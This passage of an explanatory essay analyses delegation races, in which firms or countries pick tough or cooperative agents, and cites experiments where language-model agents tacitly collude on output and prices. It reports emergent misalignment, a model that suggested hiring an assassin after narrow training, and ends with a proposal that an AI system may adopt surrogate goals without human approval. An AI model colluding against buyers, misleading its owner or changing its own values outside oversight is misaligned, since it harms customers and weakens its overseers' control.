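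Hadfield and Koh point out that human agents' preferences have practical limits, whereas people can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. This freedom does not always increase the loss. In the quantity market, owners could already set any bonus, and they settled on 12. The freedom matters more in conflicts, since few people would fight regardless of the harm to themselves, but a programmer could write an agent that would. It could also matter if principals misjudge how tough their agent should be. In Potters and Yang's experiment with strategic substitutes, the most common choice was the most competitive weight available, so some principals might have gone further without the limit.

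Owners could also use this freedom to avoid the loss by having each agent match most of any increase in the rival's output, as in the earlier example of near-collusion. A pay contract that made a manager do this would be complicated, but the instruction to an AI agent could be one sentence long.

A company can also copy one setting across thousands of interactions. The company can then find out quickly whether a tough setting gets better results, and rivals can learn how its agent behaves even if they never see the prompt. But if the setting is a mistake, the company repeats it everywhere. Suppose two companies expect 1,000 disputes with each other, all like the earlier hawk-dove game, and each chooses one agent for all of them. In the symmetric equilibrium, there is a 59% chance that both choose hawks and fight all 1,000 times. If they chose separately for each dispute, they would fight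 about as often on average, but would almost never fight every time.

### When agents hold back output

The delegation model assumes that an agent pursues the objective it receives. The student managers in Berlin who had a sales bonus came close to doing so. Language models, however, have tendencies from training before a user gives them any objective. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that theories of delegation usually assume an organisation can set and revise the limits on its own decisions. With an AI agent, the developer has already set some of those limits.

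In quantity competition, language-model agents often produce less than theory predicts for a single round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used a market with the opening example's numbers, where the margin is 15 minus total output. Two Gemini agents each had to maximise their own profit over several rounds. Both began at the Nash equilibrium output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other soon followed, and by the fifth round each was producing 3.75, which maximises their combined profit.

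| | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers have a sales bonus of 3 | 6 | 18 | 72 | 108 |
| Direct play | 5 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| The two Gemini agents | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 84.4 |

These agents cut output below the direct-play level, whereas a delegation race raises it above that level. The two firms together therefore gain about 6 compared with direct play, while buyers lose about 22. Society as a whole loses because the firms stop selling 2.5 units that buyers valued at more than they cost to make.

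The agents may have been following their instructions, since holding back output is profitable over many rounds if the other side does the same. When Yao and colleagues told the agents to consider only the current round, the agents returned to the Nash equilibrium. In the longer game, the researchers forced one agent to raise its output to 5.625, and the other responded by raising its own from 3.75 to 5. Output also rose in the last two rounds, when little future profit was left to protect.

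However, the prompts made cooperation easier. The agents cooperated when they knew both sides could gain, and in a companion game they were prompted to use a cooperative strategy. Cooperation broke down among larger groups of agents that could see only the group's total output.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4, an older model. In nine runs with two firms, some firms cut output to as little as half the Nash equilibrium level, and average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the equilibrium price. With five firms of different sizes, prices were only 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The smallest firm produced more than its equilibrium output and earned over twice its equilibrium profit, because the larger firms kept the price up.

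GPT-4 could also play competitively. It settled at the equilibrium in three runs against a rival that always produced the equilibrium output, and in three against a rival that always made its best response. So its restraint against copies of itself was probably not just a failure to work out the most profitable output.

### How far instructions change behaviour

Telling agents not to collude does not reliably stop them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete in two products and measured how far they divided the market by each specialising in one. The division was severe in 50% of runs without a ban and in 44% when the prompt forbade collusion. Fines had a much larger effect than the ban.

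The same ban seemed to affect models differently. On a scale from 0 to 4, average market division fell from 3.2 to 2.4 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.9 to 3.6 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Each average comes from only 15 runs, so chance could explain some of this difference.

Instructions had more effect in an experiment on price competition. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used prompts to make agents based on DeepSeek-R1 either patient or short-sighted. Two patient agents set prices 22% above the competitive level, a mixed pair set them 10% above, and two short-sighted agents priced competitively. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini also responded to an instruction to avoid collusion.

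A patient owner could therefore make an agent more aggressive by telling it to care only about immediate profit. But in Yao and colleagues' quantity game, this only brought output back to the direct-play level. An owner would have to make the agent value sales for their own sake to get the overproduction that a sales bonus causes. None of these experiments tested such an instruction, so we do not know how faithfully the agents would follow it.

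### Whether owners would still want hawkish agents

Owners have little to gain from aggression if their agents already cooperate fully. In the opening market, an owner who commits to a high output can earn at most the Stackelberg leader's profit of 28.1, which is what each firm earned with the cooperating Gemini agents. Leading can still raise an owner's profit if the agents cooperate only partially. For example, if each agent makes 4.5 units, each firm earns 27, so an owner could gain 1.1 by leading.

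Leading also works only if the rival's agent cuts its output in response. When one Gemini agent raised its output to 5.625 and the other responded with 5, the first firm's profit fell to 24.6. GPT-4 adjusted to a rival that never changed its output, so it might also cut its output when a rival always produces more than the equilibrium amount, but Deshpande and Jacobson did not test this.

Training a hawkish agent could also have side effects. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with security flaws. The model then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. For example, when a user described trouble with their spouse, it suggested hiring an assassin. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour leads to others.

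If training an agent to bargain ruthlessly had similar effects, the agent might also mislead its owner or mistreat customers. The experiment involved insecure code rather than hard bargaining, so this is only a possibility. It also mainly concerns users who retrain a model, since a prompt does not change the model itself.

Such side effects could stop a race if they were costly enough for the owners. In the opening example, a sales bonus raises an owner's profit by 3 if the rival has no bonus and by 2 if the rival has one. If the equivalent AI training had an expected cost of more than 3, neither owner would use it. If the cost were below 2, both would still use it and end up poorer than in the original race. Owners would ignore any harm that falls entirely on other people.

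### Obedience and cooperation

Even perfectly obedient agents can serve their principals badly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control, which is whether each agent acts as its own principal wants, from cooperation, which is whether the agents work well together.

In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Suppose the passengers value the routes in the same way as the cars. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took different roads, the passengers would get an average of 4. Sourbut and colleagues proved that a game's only equilibrium can leave the principals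 almost as badly off as the game allows, even when each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly.

Delegation races complicate this distinction. Sourbut and colleagues would count a sales bonus as worsening the alignment between owner and manager, even though the owner chose it to earn more. They do not focus on principals' responses to each other's choice of agent, which drive the race.

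Making AI agents more obedient would not end a race and could intensify it, because the agents would follow hawkish instructions more reliably. Making agents better at cooperating would help two sides that might otherwise fight. In a market, though, cooperation between sellers' agents can mean collusion at the buyers' expense.

### The developer's interests

A manager usually has one employer, but an AI agent may serve its developer's interests as well as its user's. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers that may influence an agent without the user knowing. They also note that closed commercial models usually limit how much users can customise them.

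A developer that supplies both rivals' AI agents can limit how far each rival distorts its agent's goals. In the larger quantity market, if the developer stopped both firms from setting a bonus above 6, each would earn 352 instead of 288. The limit would work only if neither firm could switch to a more permissive developer or modify a freely downloadable model.

Whether the developer would want such a limit depends on who its customers are. Suppose it receives a tenth of its customers' profits in the opening example. If it supplies only one firm, making that firm's agent aggressive raises the developer's income from 2.5 to 2.8. If it supplies both and makes both agents aggressive, its income falls from 5 to 3.6. A developer that supplies both firms therefore has a reason to prevent a race, but also a reason to help them collude. Hadfield and Koh use the term "backdoor collusion" for a developer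 selling competing firms agents that keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues note that AI companies already offer blueprints for merchant agents that can prepare price changes for a person to approve.

### Whether developers compete to offer tougher agents

Stocker and Lehr ask whether the benefits of better agents will lead to an arms race, but offer no data. In Anthropic's trading experiment, the stronger model got better prices. This gives developers a reason to compete on skill, though not necessarily on toughness.

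A developer could also influence a market by releasing a model that nobody there uses. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses data from simulated negotiations between 13 language models to study how people would choose among the models. In one example, one player released a new model, and a regulator then changed the bargaining rules to keep outcomes fair. That player's payoff rose from 0.49 to 0.52 and the other's fell from 0.50 to 0.46, although neither used the new model under the new rules. The effect in this example depended on the regulator reacting to the release.

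Firms could create a problem similar to a delegation race by choosing between existing models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) had four language-model sellers compete on price, using low-cost models from four developers. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured the following shares of the extra profit available from full collusion.

| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the extra profit from collusion | Profit of each seller |
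|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 0.176 |
| Gemini | 72% | 0.168 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 0.110 |
| GPT | None | No more than 0.082 |

Sellers using GPT did not compete their profits away. Their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers.

In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini tended to set the highest price of the three models that colluded, and the other two undercut it slightly. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

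A seller competing with Gemini might therefore choose DeepSeek to take advantage of Gemini's high prices. But if every seller chose DeepSeek, each would earn 0.110 instead of 0.168. This is still more than the competitive profit of 0.082, so it would not be a full delegation race. Buyers would also benefit from the lower prices. Lee did not test what happens when only one of the four sellers switches models, so the results do not show whether a seller would gain by switching alone. The results suggest that developers could attract customers with agents that undercut more cooperative rivals, but they are not evidence that any developer has designed its agents to do so.

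## Ways to stop the race

Two owners who reward sales would earn more if both stopped, but each would then be tempted to be the only one rewarding sales. The prospect of future losses, a mediator, or a rule that binds both owners might remove that temptation. In a conflict, principals can also make clashes less destructive without making their agents less tough.

### Repeated dealing

Suppose the two owners in the quantity market, where the price is 60 minus total output, agree to pay their managers for profit alone. They write new contracts every year, and if either breaks the agreement, both go back to rewarding sales for good. An owner who breaks it earns 450 once and 288 in every later year, instead of 400 every year. If next year's profit is worth d times as much as this year's, the owner does better to keep the agreement when

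400 ≥ 450(1 − d) + 288d.

This means d must be at least 50/162, or about 31%, the same threshold as for the subsidy treaties described earlier.

Secret cheating, which undermines many cartels, is unprofitable here because a bonus helps only if the rival's manager learns about it. The rival's owner can then usually learn about it too.

However, the rival may see only the firm's output, and a sales bonus raises output by as much as an equal fall in unit costs would. Unless owners can inspect each other's contracts or agents' instructions, they may punish a firm that has merely become more efficient. If there is a 20% chance each year that such a mistake restarts the race for good, the minimum value of next year's profit needed to deter cheating rises from 31% to 39% of this year's. A shorter punishment makes mistakes less costly. A single year of racing costs the cheater 112, which outweighs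 the gain of 50 if next year's profit is worth at least 45% as much as this year's.

An agreement not to reward sales has to include all the main rivals, because any firm outside it could reward sales at the others' expense. Customers would lose more than the owners gained, so an antitrust authority would have good reason to treat the agreement as a cartel.

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may also cooperate more than their owners agreed to. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies learning agents in repeated quantity competition. The agents can end up colluding if they remember enough of the past, care enough about the future and observe each other with little error. Buyers would then pay even more than they do when the owners play directly.

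### Limits on agents' objectives

A law, a platform or an AI developer could limit the objectives that principals may give their agents. If the largest permitted bonus is b, and b is below 12, both owners choose it and each earns

(60 − 2b)(60 + b)/9.

A limit of 3, for example, gives each owner 378. The owners do not have to trust each other, but somebody has to check their contracts and punish violations. If neither owner may reward sales at all, an owner who breaks the ban while the other obeys it gains up to 50. An inspector who examined one contract in four would therefore need a fine of more than 200 to deter violations.

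A fine that is too small may stop only one owner. Suppose the expected fine is 40 and the only choices are no bonus and a bonus of 12. If the rival obeys the ban, an owner earns 408 by breaking it and 400 by obeying. If the rival breaks the ban, the owner earns 248 by also breaking it and 256 by obeying. In equilibrium, one owner breaks the ban and the other obeys.

As with the developer's cap described earlier, a limit has to bind both owners. If one firm's AI developer forbids sales bonuses and the rival's developer allows them, the restricted owner earns 225, less than the 288 it would earn in the race.

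When firms compete on quantity, a ban on aggressive agents helps owners and hurts buyers. A ban on soft agents has the opposite effect when firms compete on price.

The case for limits is stronger in conflicts. In the earlier hawk-dove game, banning hawks, the agents who always fight, would help both principals and make fights less likely, which would also help the neighbours. But if only one side obeyed the ban, the other could send a hawk and take the whole prize.

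### Mediators for the choice of agent

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that mediators should influence which agents people choose, not just how those agents interact. They call the choice of agents an agent design game. In their invented example, two players use agents to bargain over a contract. Each can choose a strong but costly model or a cheap one, and player 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices, which improves their share.

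| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: both use cheap models, player 2 adds the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both use strong models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| The platform bans the tool: both use cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both players would prefer using strong models without the tool to what they get when they choose freely, but neither has a reason to switch alone. Banning the tool produces the highest total payoff, though player 2 ends up with slightly less than without the ban. Player 2 would therefore agree to the ban only if compensated, and player 1's gain would easily cover the compensation.

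Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from bargaining between 13 language models. Restricting both users to Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by 11%, but only if the platform also excluded one outdated Gemini model. With that model available, both users might choose it and end up worse off in total than with no restriction. In another scheme, the platform recommended pairs of models and gave users vouchers if both followed its advice. This raised their combined payoff by 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original payoff. To design either scheme, a platform needs good data on how the models perform against each other, and developers lose business when the platform steers users away from their models.

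A mediator can sometimes stop the race with only a recommendation. In the hawk-dove game, a mediator could publicly toss a coin to decide which principal should send a hawk. The loser follows the advice because sending an ordinary agent gets 0 and sending a hawk gets −1. The winner also follows it, because sending a hawk gets 4 and sending an ordinary agent gets 0.67. The two sides never fight, and each expects a payoff of 2 before the toss. They only have to check that the toss is fair and that neither has already committed to a hawk.

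Recommendations cannot stop the race in the quantity market, because each owner gains from adding a bonus whatever the other does. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) analyses a more powerful intermediary, which makes the players' choices for them. If it cannot punish a player who opts out, it cannot change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, where each owner chooses between no bonus and a bonus of 12, an owner who opts out and adds the bonus earns 448, because the intermediary still pays the rival's manager for profit alone.

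If the intermediary can respond by giving the rival's manager a bonus too, an owner who opts out earns at most 288, so both owners stay in and earn 400. But an intermediary with this power could also run a cartel. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg mainly want to prevent such collusion. They show that an intermediary that cannot punish firms cannot move them away from their ordinary equilibrium when they compete on quantity, demand is a straight line, and each extra unit costs more to make than the last.

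Each owner could also deposit a little over 50 with the mediator and get it back only if its contract contained no sales bonus. Rewarding sales would then no longer be profitable, whatever the other owner did. Both owners would have to agree to the scheme and let the mediator see their contracts, including any side payments. If the scheme worked, customers would again pay higher prices.

### Safe Pareto improvements

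A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to agents' instructions that leave no principal worse off, no matter how the agents would otherwise have played. They call such changes safe because the principals do not have to predict what their agents would have done.

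In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. Each commission can send an army or only the country's leader, and can either demand the desert or refrain. A country that sends only its leader gets −5 against one that sends an army, which gets 5. Sending an army is therefore better whatever the other side does, so the commissions only have to decide whether to demand the desert.

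| | Country B demands | Country B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Country A demands | War: −3 each | A gets 2, B gets 0 |
| Country A refrains | A gets 0, B gets 2 | 1 each |

The countries can avoid war by changing both commissions' instructions:

1. Each country forbids its commission to raise an army, so the commission can only send the leader to demand the desert or refrain.
2. Each country tells its commission to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3, like a war. In reality, such a clash is worth 1 to each country.
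3. The commissions now face the same payoffs as in the table, so they should make the same choices as before.
4. If they would have gone to war, the leaders clash instead and each country gets 1 rather than −3. In every other case, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

The second instruction is a distortion because it makes the commissions fear something that does not harm their countries. Without it, both commissions would always demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country that expected to get 2 because the other would back down might reject that arrangement. With the distortion, the side that would have backed down still backs down.

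The countries do not need to know how likely war is. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Both countries have to agree, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Each country must also be able to see the other's instructions and be sure that the commission will follow them.

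Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if context affects how agents play. A commission that knows a clash of leaders is harmless might not fear it as much as a war, even if its instructions tell it to.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

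Proving that an agent has really adopted a new objective may be hard. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore proposes agreements about observable actions. In one example, two countries each choose whether to claim part of a sea route with their navy or by diplomatic announcement. Each first writes its choice on paper, and the two then carry out the plan they agreed in advance for that pair of choices.

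| Choices on paper | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the navy | −10 each | −4 each |
| Only one chooses the navy | 5 for that country, 0 for the other | 5 for that country, 2 for the other |
| Neither chooses the navy | 2 each | 3.2 each |

If both write "navy", for example, they toss a coin between war and joint control, which gives each an average of −4. Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2, so the countries have the same reasons as before to choose one action over the other, but every outcome is at least as good for both.

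An ordinary compromise might fail here. If both countries expect to win 5, no fixed deal can satisfy them, because it can give each of them at most 3.5. The agreement avoids this problem because the countries do not have to agree on who would have won.

Observers can check whether the countries obeyed the coin, but the countries also need a reason to obey it, since both would prefer to ignore it if it came up for war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that reputation or legal contracts could enforce such promises, though a court seems unlikely to order two countries to fight.

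Payments can reduce the need for such threats. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, November 2026) studies games in which the parties can promise to pay each other depending on what they have written. In randomly generated games, these promises made safe improvements substantially more common and more valuable. The paper also shows that if the parties can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on their written choices, a safe improvement exists in almost every game where the parties' combined payoff can vary.

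### Why principals might still refuse

If fights become less damaging, principals may send tougher agents. Suppose an agreement halves the damage from a fight in the hawk-dove game from 6 to 3, while ordinary agents still behave as if it were 6. Two hawks then get 0.5 each instead of −1. If the principals sent hawks only as often as before, each would expect 1.08. But each now does better with a hawk whatever the other sends, so both send hawks, which always fight, and each principal gets 0.5. This is more than the 0.15 each would expect without the agreement, but they lose over half of the possible gain.

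The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, discusses this problem in its research agenda. One safeguard would be for each side to make the same demands whether or not the other joins the agreement. But an agent might demand 60% in both cases because it expects an agreement, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known there would be none. The organisation has not settled whether principals would need to rule this out too.

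*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that bargain as they normally would but switch to a better outcome if their demands are incompatible. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper showed that each side would choose such a program for itself under certain conditions. For example, each side must be able to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances, and must not expect that those who reject the agreement will bargain harder against those who accept it.

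The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. In the desert example, another peaceful option could give the whole desert to one country when the leaders clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country could accept whichever improvement the other prefers and would often still gain, because it would avoid war.

Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the justification gap. Even if new instructions are better than the default for everyone, a principal might do even better with a third set of instructions. For example, a country that could be the first to commit publicly to sending an army and demanding the desert would get 2 if the other backed down.

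These agreements are also safe only for the parties that make them. Two sellers could both gain from an agreement that raises prices for their customers, and two countries could peacefully divide a desert without asking the people who live there.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. Its concern is that developers or early AI systems might rule them out by accident, for example by making permanent commitments too soon. Its agenda has three parts:

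- **Testing current models.** Researchers will look for cases where models recommend commitments that would prevent safe improvements, or misunderstand how those improvements work. They will also test whether simple measures help, such as giving models reading material on the subject.
- **Studying incentives.** They want to know when each side would choose to take part, and what might stop later AI systems from doing so. They plan to use the results to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where this is cheap.
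- **Preparing to use AI researchers.** They are building a benchmark to find out which parts of this research they can hand over to AI. They have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the concepts involved.

One proposal is for AI systems to have surrogate goals, which are extra things a system cares about but its developers don't mind losing, so that others threaten those instead of what the developers value. A rule against AI systems changing their values without human approval could prevent a system from adopting such a goal when no human can be reached. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals in such cases, and judges the added risk minimal. But a system could misuse the exception if it could decide for itself that nobody was available or that a new goal counted as a surrogate. Developers would need a way to verify both claims, and if they got this wrong, the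 harm could fall on people who had no part in the agreement.
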